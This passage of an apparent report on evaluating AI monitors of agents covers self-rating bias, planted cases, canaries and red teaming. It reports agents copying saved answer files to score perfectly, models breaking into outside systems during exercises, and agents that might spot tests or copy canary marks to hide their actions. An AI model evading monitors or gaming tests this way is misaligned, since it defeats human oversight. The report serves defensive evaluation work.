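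When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, a randomly chosen working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. This fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated them in answer to a follow-up question and 89% when it rated them in the same reply, mainly because it gave its broken patches higher ratings. In one of the security tests, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just sent the documents itself. Such reversals were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction.

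More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The large changes in ratings came when the action was already part of the model's side of the conversation. When the researchers instead presented a patch in a new conversation and told the model that it was the author, the ratings typically changed by less than half a point out of ten.

A company could easily miss this bias in testing, because people usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by humans or other models, where the bias is often weak or absent. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier work, it still separated good from bad with 99% accuracy by the same measure. A developer who relied on that result could set a threshold that misses far more bad patches once a model starts reviewing its own work. The bias did sometimes appear with examples the monitor hadn't written, especially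 in the computer-use scenarios.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, and the effect in long agent sessions is unknown. But the company can easily avoid the problem by copying the transcript into a new conversation and asking for a verdict there. A follow-up question in the same conversation takes less computation, because the model has already processed the transcript, but that is a poor reason to accept a worse monitor. A buyer should ask which format the supplier uses and whether it tested the monitor on actions the same model had just produced.

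### The strongest model or a different one

Once a company has chosen the format, it still has to choose a model, and there is good evidence for using the most accurate one available, even if it resembles the agent. In Kohli's study, the best single model matched or beat the vote of all nine. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of the 15 got 84.3%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

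The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use shows why accuracy can matter more than difference. If two monitors miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of harmful sessions, and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of harmful sessions. If a similar second monitor also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the first monitor's, then 4.6% of harmful sessions get past both. If the second monitor is very different and misses 30%, with a correlation of only 0.2, then 5.7% get past both.

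The main argument for a different model is that a monitor may miss the agent's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine AI judges tested gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% from a Llama model that was more accurate. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, so this problem may grow.

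The results on voting are also a poor guide to how a second monitor would work in practice, because a company can send a session to a human reviewer if either monitor flags it. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and a vote could not pick out the correct answers, but a human reviewer often can. Mohl and colleagues found that letting a flag from either model count also produces more false alarms.

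On this evidence, the main monitor should be the strongest model the company can afford, run in a new conversation. The second detector should use different evidence, such as network connections, changed files or permissions, because another AI model reading the same transcripts is likely to miss many of the same things. If the company chooses a second model anyway, its record of catching the main monitor's confirmed misses matters more than its brand.

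The result is hard to interpret when a second detector finds almost nothing new. If only 5 of its 300 cases had been missing from the first list, the estimated catch rate would be 98%. The first monitor might be that good, or both detectors might miss the same harmful sessions. The company would need harmful sessions from another source to find out which.

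## Test the monitor on planted cases with known answers

A company that needs another source of harmful sessions can make them itself. In ground-truth seeding, testers write harmful cases, mix them with ordinary ones and count how many of the planted cases the monitor flags. Because they know which cases they planted, they can count the misses without reading hundreds of thousands of harmless sessions. It is much harder to show that the monitor would do as well on real cases.

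### Planted faults in software

Harlan Mills proposed a version of this for computer programs in a 1972 technical report at IBM. As *Software Quality* describes it, one member of the test team deliberately puts a known number of faults into a program, and the others then find as many faults as they can. Suppose they find 40 of 50 planted faults, along with 24 real ones. They found 80% of the planted faults, and if they also found 80% of the real ones, the real total is:

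24 × 50 / 40 = 30

Six real faults are still in the program. This is capture-recapture again, with the planted faults as the marked animals.

Chance alone makes the estimate fairly imprecise. Finding 40 of 50 planted cases is compatible with a true catch rate of 67% to 89%, which puts the real total between about 27 and 36. That range would be wider if it also accounted for chance in how the monitor found the 24 real cases.

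The bigger risk is that the planted faults are unlike the real ones. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page on software testing, states that the share of planted faults found measures the testing as a whole only if those faults are representative of actual ones. If real faults were harder to spot and the testers had found only half of them, 24 of the 48 would remain in the program, four times as many as the formula suggests.

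### How to run the test

For a monitor that reads agent sessions, the work goes roughly like this:

1. List the kinds of harm that the monitor should catch, such as data theft, sabotaged research and weakened software tests. Past incidents belong on the list, and so do suggestions from people who had no part in building the monitor.
2. Build several dozen cases of each kind, ranging from blatant to subtle. For each one, make a harmless copy with the same task and format but without the harmful action.
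3. Mix the cases with ordinary sessions, and keep them rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect them.
4. Keep the cases and the answers from the monitor's developers, and don't tell reviewers which sessions are planted.
5. Run everything through the full pipeline at the everyday threshold, with the usual filters and reviewers, and record where each case stops.
6. Report the results separately for each kind of harm, with intervals, and give the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

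Suppose the invented company plants 200 harmful sessions, 50 of each of four kinds, and the monitor flags 190. Its catch rate is 95%, as in the supplier's brochure, with an interval from 91% to 97%. But the ten misses could all be of one kind, such as sessions in which an agent weakened a software test. The catch rate for that kind would then be 80%, with an interval from 67% to 89%. The monitor would have caught 50 out of 50 for each of the other three kinds, but by the rule of three, its true rate for each could still be as low as 94%.

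### What happens after the flag

A flag is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the invented company's test, automated filters sort the flagged sessions, and human reviewers then decide which ones to escalate.

| Stage | Planted sessions remaining | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the session | 190 | 95% | 95% |
| Session reaches a reviewer | 152 | 80% | 76% |
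| Reviewer escalates it | 137 | 90% | 68.5% |

The monitor catches 95% of the planted harmful sessions, but the whole system catches 68.5%, with an interval from 62% to 75%. Of the 63 harmful sessions that nobody escalated, the monitor missed 10, the filters dropped 38 and the reviewers dismissed 15. A perfect monitor would raise the system's catch rate only to about 72%, while filters that dropped none of the sessions the monitor flagged would raise it to about 86%. The company should therefore work on the filters first, which it could not have learned from the monitor's catch rate.

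Even 68.5% is too high if the testers feed the planted sessions straight into the monitor, because the test doesn't measure coverage, the share of the agents' activity that the monitor reads. If that share is only 80%, and harm is spread evenly across the activity, the end-to-end catch rate is about 55%.

GovAI looked for figures of this kind in its 2026 study of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor AI agents working inside the companies. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to include harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many of the flagged ones then reach a person. OpenAI publishes how closely its monitor agrees with staff reports. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not judge from this information how well either company's offline monitoring works.

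The missing figure for Anthropic matters a great deal because only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a human reviewer. If the filters chose at random, they would almost certainly drop all 190 of the invented company's hits. Anthropic's filters are presumably far better than that, but the published flag rates don't show how much better. Human review is rare at OpenAI too. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from the company's reporting that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions received further review.

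GovAI recommends that companies:

- report the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of deployment;
- report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that the pipeline sends to human review;
- report the share of those reviewed transcripts that reviewers escalate;
- report the time between an attack and its detection;
- make sure that synthetic attacks are similar to the real attacks they stand for, because otherwise the figures for review and escalation mean little.

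The invented company could report 76% for review and 90% for escalation, but it would still have to report how long each escalation took. A reviewer who escalates a data theft three weeks later has technically caught it, but the data is already gone. A buyer can ask how many of the 137 escalations came within a day, or within whatever time the company would need to limit the damage.

### The DARPA intrusion tests

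Computer security researchers ran into trouble with planted cases more than 25 years ago. In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored large tests of intrusion detection systems, which watch computers and networks for signs of a break-in. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the tests and generated both the ordinary traffic and the attacks, because recordings of real traffic would have raised privacy problems and details of real attacks were sensitive.

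*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, describes a test with more than 200 attacks of 58 types, set against background traffic meant to resemble that of a government site with hundreds of users. The eight research sites that took part received three weeks of data for training their systems and two weeks for the test. False alarms came to fewer than ten a day.

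McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) questioned whether such results would carry over to a real network. The evaluators had compared their artificial traffic with traffic from Air Force bases in some respects, such as the words used in emails, but McHugh found no published evidence that a detector would raise as many false alarms on it as on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of junk, including malformed data and sudden floods of messages from badly written software, and some of it looks just like an attack. As far as McHugh could tell, the evaluators had not considered including such junk.

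The artificial network also carried little traffic, between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on the four training days McHugh checked. A university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. The laboratory reported false alarms per day, and McHugh estimated that this number might be ten to a hundred times higher at realistic traffic levels. An operator who faced that many alarms would have to make the detector less sensitive, and would then catch fewer attacks than the test suggested.

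McHugh objected to the mix of attacks as well. The 1998 data contained the following:

| Type of attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user gains full control of a machine | 114 |
| Outsider gains a user's access | 34 |
| Attacker overloads or crashes a service | 99 |
| Attacker probes for weaknesses | 64 |

Probes made up about a fifth of these attacks, although they were by far the most common kind in reality. Suppose a detector catches 30% of probes and 90% of everything else. It would catch 78% of the attacks in the table, but only 36% of those on a network where nine in ten attacks are probes. The laboratory's staff played down the overall rate, but DARPA wanted a single number for comparing systems.

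The test material also gave away information about where attacks were likely. In the 1998 test data, 85 of the 120 attacks targeted the same three machines. Anyone who noticed during training that attackers went after only a few machines could have set a detector to ignore the rest, which would have reduced its false alarms without making it any better at recognising attacks. McHugh accused nobody of doing this, but the developers ran their own systems in the test after receiving seven weeks of training data with the attacks labelled, so they had every opportunity to fit their systems to patterns in how the laboratory built its data.

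McHugh did not show that the results were wrong, and when considering whether the artificial data mattered, wrote "Perhaps and perhaps not". McHugh's complaint was that the evaluators, who had the burden of proof, had published no pilot study or other check that would settle the question. I think buyers should apply the same rule, so that a supplier who wants credit for a score on artificial cases has to show why it applies to real ones. Members of the Lincoln team and researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, later acknowledged in *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that the field still had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test these products.

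McHugh accepted as beyond question that in both years the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, whatever the faults of the background traffic or the scoring. A bad score on planted cases is usually more trustworthy than a good one, because most of the likely flaws in a test make it too easy.

McHugh also praised the evaluators' decision in 1999 to start asking developers to explain their misses. The developers had deliberately left out many of the missed attacks while they concentrated on their methods, and could have added them later. The invented company should ask its supplier to explain the monitor's ten misses. A missing instruction may take an afternoon to fix, while a monitor that cannot follow what the agent's code does may need replacing.

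### Why AI monitors can score too well

Planted cases tend to be easier to catch than real ones because the tester has to be certain that a case is harmful before counting it as a miss, and the simplest way to be certain is to make the harm obvious. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23% depending only on how they made the planted cases.

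Planted sessions may also share features that have nothing to do with harm, such as invented customer names or being much shorter than real sessions. A monitor could learn to flag those features, so the testers need harmless copies that share them. The invented company's monitor flags only 0.06% of ordinary harmless sessions. If it flagged 190 of the 200 harmful planted sessions but also 180 of their 200 harmless copies, it would be responding mostly to the way the testers had built them.

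*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used such pairs to test the monitoring of AI systems that handle financial audits. For each of 100 companies, the test used one clean set of artificial audit documents and one set with a planted error. The planted errors were statistically indistinguishable from the clean baselines. Without the clean copies, an alert on a set with an error might have looked like a catch.

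Another problem arises when the same people, or the same AI model, produce both the monitor and the test. If a supplier's engineers write the monitor's instructions and the planted cases, the two will reflect the same ideas about what harm looks like. An AI model that writes the cases may leave out the kinds of harm it would also overlook as a monitor. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) starts from real examples, but the AI model Gemma 4 wrote the rest of its test material. The researchers therefore tried other models as monitors to see whether the results depended on Gemma both writing the material and monitoring it. A buyer can ask for the same check and, better still, for someone outside the supplier to write some of the cases.

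Test cases can also leak into the monitor's development. Once engineers have adjusted a monitor until it catches a particular set of cases, its score on that set is a poor guide to how well it will catch others. This can happen unintentionally, for example if a supplier publishes its test cases and a later model is trained on them, or if an engineer fixes last year's misses one by one and then reruns last year's test.

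Mohl and colleagues found few clear examples in their ordinary transcripts of the flaws they wanted to detect, so they altered tasks and instructions to produce more. They used these artificial examples only to develop their scanners, then froze the scanners and measured them on separate transcripts with no artificial flaws. A company with too few real harmful sessions to do this can at least hold back some planted cases from development and write new ones for each round.

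The hardest cases to plant are those nobody has thought of. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic had not anticipated these incidents in its pre-release tests, and had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

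Anthropic also ran one of its offline monitors over recordings of three of the incidents. In one, the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack. In the most serious, it flagged about 1%, and Anthropic concluded that it would probably have missed the incident. Three incidents are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and these figures are shares of actions, not sessions. But a company that had tested only on cases like the first could have been badly overconfident about catching the most serious one. Anthropic has since added these situations to its tests of new models, and expects that other gaps remain.

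### Evidence that planted cases resemble real ones

Testers can make realistic cases by starting with real records and changing as little as possible. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether controllers and pilots follow procedures. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, and nobody can stage them with aircraft in flight. The researchers therefore took recorded events and changed one detail in each, for example by removing a required response or making it half a second late.

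They used these altered events only to test whether the software applied its rules correctly. To find out how well it worked in practice, they ran it separately on real traffic and compared its alerts with experts' judgments, counting repeated alerts about one situation as a single detection. A supplier should also test its monitor on real cases, because planted cases may show that the monitor does what its designers intended, but not that it works well in practice.

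At the invented company, reviewers confirmed that 300 real sessions flagged by the second detector were harmful. The monitor had flagged 240 of them, or 80%, compared with 95% of the planted cases. With samples of this size, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Unless reviewers wrongly confirmed many of the second detector's finds, the planted cases were easier for the monitor to catch than the real ones.

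Matching rates would have been encouraging, but the match could be a coincidence if the planted and real cases involve different kinds of harm, so the company should compare the rates for each kind separately. It could also show people planted and real harmful sessions mixed together and ask them to pick out the planted ones. If people can reliably tell them apart, the company should find out which clues they used and remove those clues before the next test.

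Another useful check is to have two teams build cases separately and see whether the monitor scores about the same on both sets. Stephen Moshier, an early researcher on software that finds particular words in recorded speech, told McHugh that changing the test collection changed the outcome of comparisons between systems. The results became stable only after the researchers made the collection much larger. If a monitor catches 95% of one team's cases and 70% of the other's, the supplier can't justify reporting just the 95%, and averaging the two would hide how much the result depends on who wrote the test.

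These comparisons cannot cover a kind of harm that appears in neither the planted cases nor the known real ones. The company can leave fewer such gaps if it sorts the misses found by its random samples and second detector by kind, then plants cases of any kind its testers left out.

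## Send harmless test items through the live system

In canary injection, the operator sends harmless, recognisable items through the live system and checks that each one produces a flag and that a person deals with it. This tests whether the monitor is currently running, still receives every stream of activity, and has anybody answering its flags. Planted cases can show how well a monitor recognises certain kinds of harm, but they don't test these things.

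A monitor can easily stop receiving part of the traffic because somebody renames a log folder, a password expires, or a new product sends its records to a different server. The number of flags then falls, which can look like good news. When one setting turned off logging for Anthropic's contractor traffic, a daily test item sent from a contractor's account could have exposed the fault within a day.

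Security teams also use the word "canary" for a decoy credential, such as a password left where an intruder might find it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so any use identifies an intruder, as Wahi (2026) explains in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*. A decoy may go untouched for years without anything being wrong, but a canary sent through a monitor should always raise a flag, so a missing flag means something is broken.

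### The EICAR test file

Antivirus software has had a standard test item since the early 1990s. The EICAR test file, named after the European antivirus institute that publishes it, is a line of 68 characters that anyone can type into a text editor. It contains no virus code and only prints a message identifying itself when run, but most antivirus products react as if it were a virus. Its creators wanted a file that a helpdesk worker could read out over the phone, according to AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper from an industry body for testing standards. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

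Detecting the file shows only that a product is installed and switched on. The product looks for those exact characters at the start of a very short file, so it could pass this test and miss every real virus. Failing the test doesn't prove that a product is bad, because makers aren't required to support the file. Some testers have altered the file to compare how sophisticated different products are. AMTSO considers this pointless because an altered copy is neither the test file nor malicious, so there is no reason for a product to react to it.

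The file can also show how deeply a scanner looks inside archives. EICAR offers it as a plain file, inside a zip archive, and inside an archive within another archive. A scanner that reacts only to the first two doesn't look inside nested archives, however well it judges the files it opens. Companies also use the file to stage a virus incident and check whether staff follow procedure.

For an AI monitor, the equivalent could be a session in which a script poses as an agent and copies fake customer records to an outside address that the company secretly owns.

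### One unconnected route in ten

Suppose the invented company's agents have ten routes into production, including a coding tool, a customer-service desk and a set of overnight jobs. The company sends one canary a day through each route for 30 days.

| | Canaries sent | Canaries caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine routes | 270 | 270 | 100% |
| Tenth route | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten routes | 300 | 270 | 90% |

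The tenth route probably isn't connected, because a monitor that caught 90% on every route would almost never miss 30 canaries in a row on one of them. A manager who saw only the 90% might think the monitor misses one item in ten everywhere and ask the supplier for a better model, which wouldn't fix the connection. The company should investigate each missed canary when it happens, because waiting for a monthly average would leave the route unwatched for weeks after the first failure.

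The 90% also doesn't measure how much activity the monitor reads, because the company sent the same number of canaries through every route regardless of traffic. If the tenth route carried 400,000 of the month's 1,000,000 sessions, the monitor would read only 60% of sessions. Even if it caught 95% of harmful sessions on the other routes, it would catch only 57% overall, assuming harmful sessions were equally common on every route.

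The other nine routes had perfect scores, but by the rule of three, a route that catches 30 out of 30 canaries could still be losing up to 10% of its sessions at random. Any route missing from the list would get no canaries.

The company should also record how far each canary gets and how long each step takes. A canary sent early on a Sunday may reach the queue within seconds and then wait until Monday for a reviewer.

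### Fictional threats at airports

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb, so an airport could go for years without learning whether they would notice one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, or TIP, which adds pre-recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of real passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works:

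1. The software chooses between 1% and 4% of bags and lays a fictional threat over the image at a random position.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. If the threat was fictional, a message immediately says so. The screener then examines the same bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real threat.
4. If the software had added nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for explosives.

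A screener who misses a fictional threat also gets a message. The system records every hit and miss. The hit rate is a catch rate, the share of fictional threats that the screener detected, and the airport can calculate it because it knows how many the screener was shown.

European Union rules require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before they resume work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Real threats are too rare to show which screeners need help, and a missed threat may never be discovered. Threat image projection (TIP) gives the airport enough known cases to act before a real threat gets through.

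A score that can take someone off the job needs to be reliable. Some fictional threats are much harder to spot than others, and a screener may happen to get mostly easy ones. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million TIP results from 728 screeners at one European airport. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. To do this, they split each screener's results in half and checked how closely the halves agreed across screeners.

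About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the average hit rate was below 90%. That is good enough for a first indication, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. A standard formula shows what more images would achieve. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability:

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

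Doubling 100 images to 200 therefore raises the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. The formula fitted the airport's data well, but the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.8 grew over the four years. It averaged 214 and reached 324 in the last six months, when more than 80% of screeners had not seen that many. Hit rates had risen until most screeners scored close to the maximum, which made them hard to tell apart. The screeners may have improved or got used to the images. The researchers advise replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

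A hit rate, like any catch rate, should be reported with a false alarm rate. In Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, individual screeners stopped between 0% and 19% of the bags that had no fictional threat, so some may have had high hit rates because they stopped more bags. Screeners of checked luggage don't see the passengers, so the system can show them complete pre-recorded bags, including harmless ones, and measure both rates.

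The hit rate also depends on the mix of test images. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance* (Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, 2008) analysed 16,329 TIP records from about 700 screeners. The threat's orientation affected detection most, followed by how much other objects covered it. Areas that X-rays barely penetrated had a small effect, while clutter and bag size had no significant effect. If an airport added more images of guns at awkward angles, its hit rate could fall even though its screeners were as good as before. A company with canaries of varying difficulty should likewise compare results for the same kinds of canary from month to month.

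Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images for realism. About 24% had visible faults, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In 26%, the scenario was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Altogether, 34% had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

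Such images are probably easier to spot than real threats, which would make hit rates too high. The visible faults alone seem to raise them only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same three researchers showed the images to 83 other screeners. Threats that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but the researchers estimated that fixing this would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. That estimate doesn't include the effect of implausible hiding places.

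Buser and colleagues found that screeners with higher TIP scores also did better in covert tests with real prohibited items, though hit rates were lower in those tests. TIP can therefore help an airport tell stronger screeners from weaker ones, but a screener who detects 90% of fictional threats will probably detect a smaller share of real ones.

### Why people miss rare targets

TIP may also improve the performance it measures by making targets less rare. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-search game spotted 92% of illegal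 items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, though some of the rare items may also have been harder to see.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to say one was present, but they remained about as good at telling targets from other objects. This is like raising a monitor's threshold, which leads to fewer false alarms and more misses. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be smaller than the average suggests.

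If people become more cautious because they rarely see a target, showing them extra targets should help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. The share of targets found in the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms.

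The benefit didn't extend to targets that the extra trials left out. When students searched for either a T or an O, and the extra trials all contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. A company that sends only canaries about data theft may therefore make its reviewers better at noticing data theft, but not sabotage.

Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also raised false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better than having two people screen each image. Caruso and colleagues found that the prevalence effect was stronger when people got feedback after every trial, perhaps because most of it confirmed that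 there was no target. Airport screeners get less of this feedback, because no message appears when they correctly pass an ordinary bag.

At the invented company, 40% of flagged sessions are harmful, so the people who review flags see plenty of real cases. The prevalence effect is a bigger concern for those who read random samples of unflagged sessions, where perhaps one in 10,000 is harmful. Mixing known harmful sessions into those samples would let the company measure how much its reviewers overlook, and may also keep them alert. But if the company adds these sessions only during an audit, its reviewers may miss more afterwards than the audit suggests.

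### How to run canaries

One canary a day on each route is enough to find a broken connection within about a day. The invented company's 300 canaries add little to a million sessions, but the 270 that the monitor catches would join a queue of 1,000 flags, so more than a fifth of what reviewers read would be tests. The company could automatically remove most of the flagged canaries before they reach reviewers.

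Scoring individual reviewers takes longer. If ten reviewers split 270 canaries a month evenly, each would see 27 and need nearly four months to reach 100. The airport figure is only a rough guide, because reading agent sessions is a different task.

Reviewers can know that the company uses canaries, just as airport screeners know they are tested, but they shouldn't know when to expect one or which sessions are tests. The company should send canaries at random times and keep a separate register of them. Someone with access to the register must always be on call, so that a test doesn't lead the company to shut down a service or phone the police.

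Frequent tests can also lead people to dismiss real threats. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once they see a message that TIP added nothing to the image. That message should make them more concerned, because whatever they noticed is really in the bag. A company should likewise make sure that reviewers keep investigating a suspicious session after they learn it isn't a canary.

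Cleaning up after a canary can be difficult. EICAR warns that antivirus software may lock the test file and prevent the user from deleting it. An automatic response to an AI canary might suspend an account, cancel a password or stop an agent halfway through a job. The company should use invented data and accounts that no customer depends on, and work out beforehand how to undo every such response.

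Canaries also have to stay out of the incident figures. If the invented company counted its 270 caught canaries as harmful sessions, it would report 670 hits among 1,270 flags, a precision of 53% instead of the true 40%. It should identify canaries from the register rather than by the mark they carry, because an attacker could copy the mark to get a harmful session ignored. A worm called Bat/Bwg.a began with the EICAR characters, and many antivirus products mistook it for the harmless test file, according to AMTSO. EICAR and the antivirus makers later tightened the file's definition.

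Real finds also need their own category. Hofer and Schwaninger note that when a screener finds a real threat in a cabin bag, the TIP system records a "non-TIP alarm", just as it does for a false alarm. Treating all of these records as mistakes would count the screener's most important catches against them.

### AI systems that recognise tests

Airport screeners sometimes recognise a fictional threat because it looks artificial. An AI model may likewise be able to recognise a canary from placeholder names, an unusually tidy task or wrongdoing that is too obvious.

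Like unrealistic planted cases, recognisable canaries can inflate the monitor's score. A flag still shows that the session reached the monitor. But the monitor might classify a canary as a harmless test and let it pass, which the company could mistake for a broken connection. A plain marker that the monitor has instructions to flag, like the EICAR file, avoids this confusion.

The monitored agents may also recognise tests. If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. Scripted canaries avoid this problem because they test the monitor and the reviewers, not the agent's choices. But an agent that can read the logs might learn from the canaries which routes are monitored, or copy their marks to disguise its own actions as tests. The company should therefore keep the register and the canaries' designs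 where its agents can't read them.

The company can base canaries on recorded sessions, as it can for planted cases, and should also look for clues outside the text that could reveal a test, such as a newly created account or an odd delay. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked nine screeners whether computer noises or a short lag ever gave away a fictional threat, and all nine said no. The company can also send pairs of canaries that are identical except that one has obvious signs of a test. If the monitor flags the two groups at very different rates, it is probably reacting to those signs. Equal rates don't prove that it can't recognise tests, because both groups may share an unnoticed clue.

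### Unpassable cases

A system can also score too well on a test because it has seen the answers. Wahi found this with AI agents that analysed contracts and checked legal compliance. One set of 47 test cases included a faulty one, which an agent could pass only by reporting a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. No honest analysis would do that, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47. The agents had found saved files from earlier tests and copied the expected answers. When Wahi removed the files and the agents' tools, the score fell to 68.1%. Across six sets of tests, every run with access to the answers scored 100%, while runs without access scored between 35.3% and 88.9%.

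Wahi now proposes planting an unpassable "canary case" in every set of tests, so that a perfect score automatically triggers an audit. Nobody has to guess how the answers might leak. These cases belong in offline tests, but in live traffic the operator needs canaries that a working monitor will catch, so that a miss reveals a fault.

A buyer could adapt the idea to check whether a supplier has seen the answer key, by including a few harmless sessions in an offline test and marking them as harmful in the key. A monitor that flags only 0.06% of harmless sessions would be very unlikely to flag even one of them by accident. A monitor with a 20% false alarm rate could plausibly flag one by accident, but it would flag three out of three less than 1% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The buyer would have to leave these sessions out when calculating the catch rate. A supplier who had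 seen the key could still avoid suspicion by getting a few answers wrong on purpose.

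## Have an outside red team test the monitor

In external red teaming, a company asks outsiders to try to get past its monitor. Like a real attacker, and perhaps an AI agent, they can learn from a failed attempt and try something else. Canaries and planted cases stay the same when the monitor catches them. MITRE's product tests also imitate skilled attackers, but they use only the known methods of particular groups, while a red team can look for any method that works.

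The exercise shows whether capable people with a certain amount of time and access can get past the monitor, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor catches ordinary harm.

### Seven unnoticed attempts out of twelve

Suppose the invented company hires a red team, which tries 12 times to get the company's agents to do something harmful. Staff notice five of the attempts, or 42%. That figure isn't a catch rate for the company's ordinary traffic, though a manager might report it as "42% caught" and compare it with the supplier's 95%.

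The red team designed all its attempts to evade the monitor, but most harmful sessions involve no evasion, such as when an agent deletes a shared folder by mistake. Suppose 500 of a month's sessions are harmful, and five of them are the work of skilled opponents. If the monitor catches 80% of the other 495 and two of the five, its overall catch rate is 398 / 500, or 79.6%. Catching all five would raise the rate only to 80.2%, even though the three it missed might do more damage than everything else that month. The overall rate is therefore almost no help in judging how the monitor does against skilled opponents, and the red team's result can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

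The 42% also depends on when the team stops. If staff caught the first five attempts, and the team then found a gap and used it every time from the sixth attempt on, the share caught would fall with each further attempt.

| Attempts before the team stops | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 12 | 5 | 42% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |

The monitor is equally good in all four rows. A margin of error around the 42% wouldn't help, because the attempts aren't a random sample.

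The company learns from the seven unnoticed attempts that a team with this skill, access and time can get harmful work past the monitor and the people behind it, though one such attempt would have been enough to establish that. It next needs to find out how many separate weaknesses the attempts relied on, how long the team took to find the first, how much damage each attempt could have done, and where each one got through. The monitor may never have received the session, may have read it and passed it, or may have raised a flag that nobody followed up, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

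### Covert tests at US airports

In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), posing as passengers, had got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs or oversees the checkpoints, is part of the same department.

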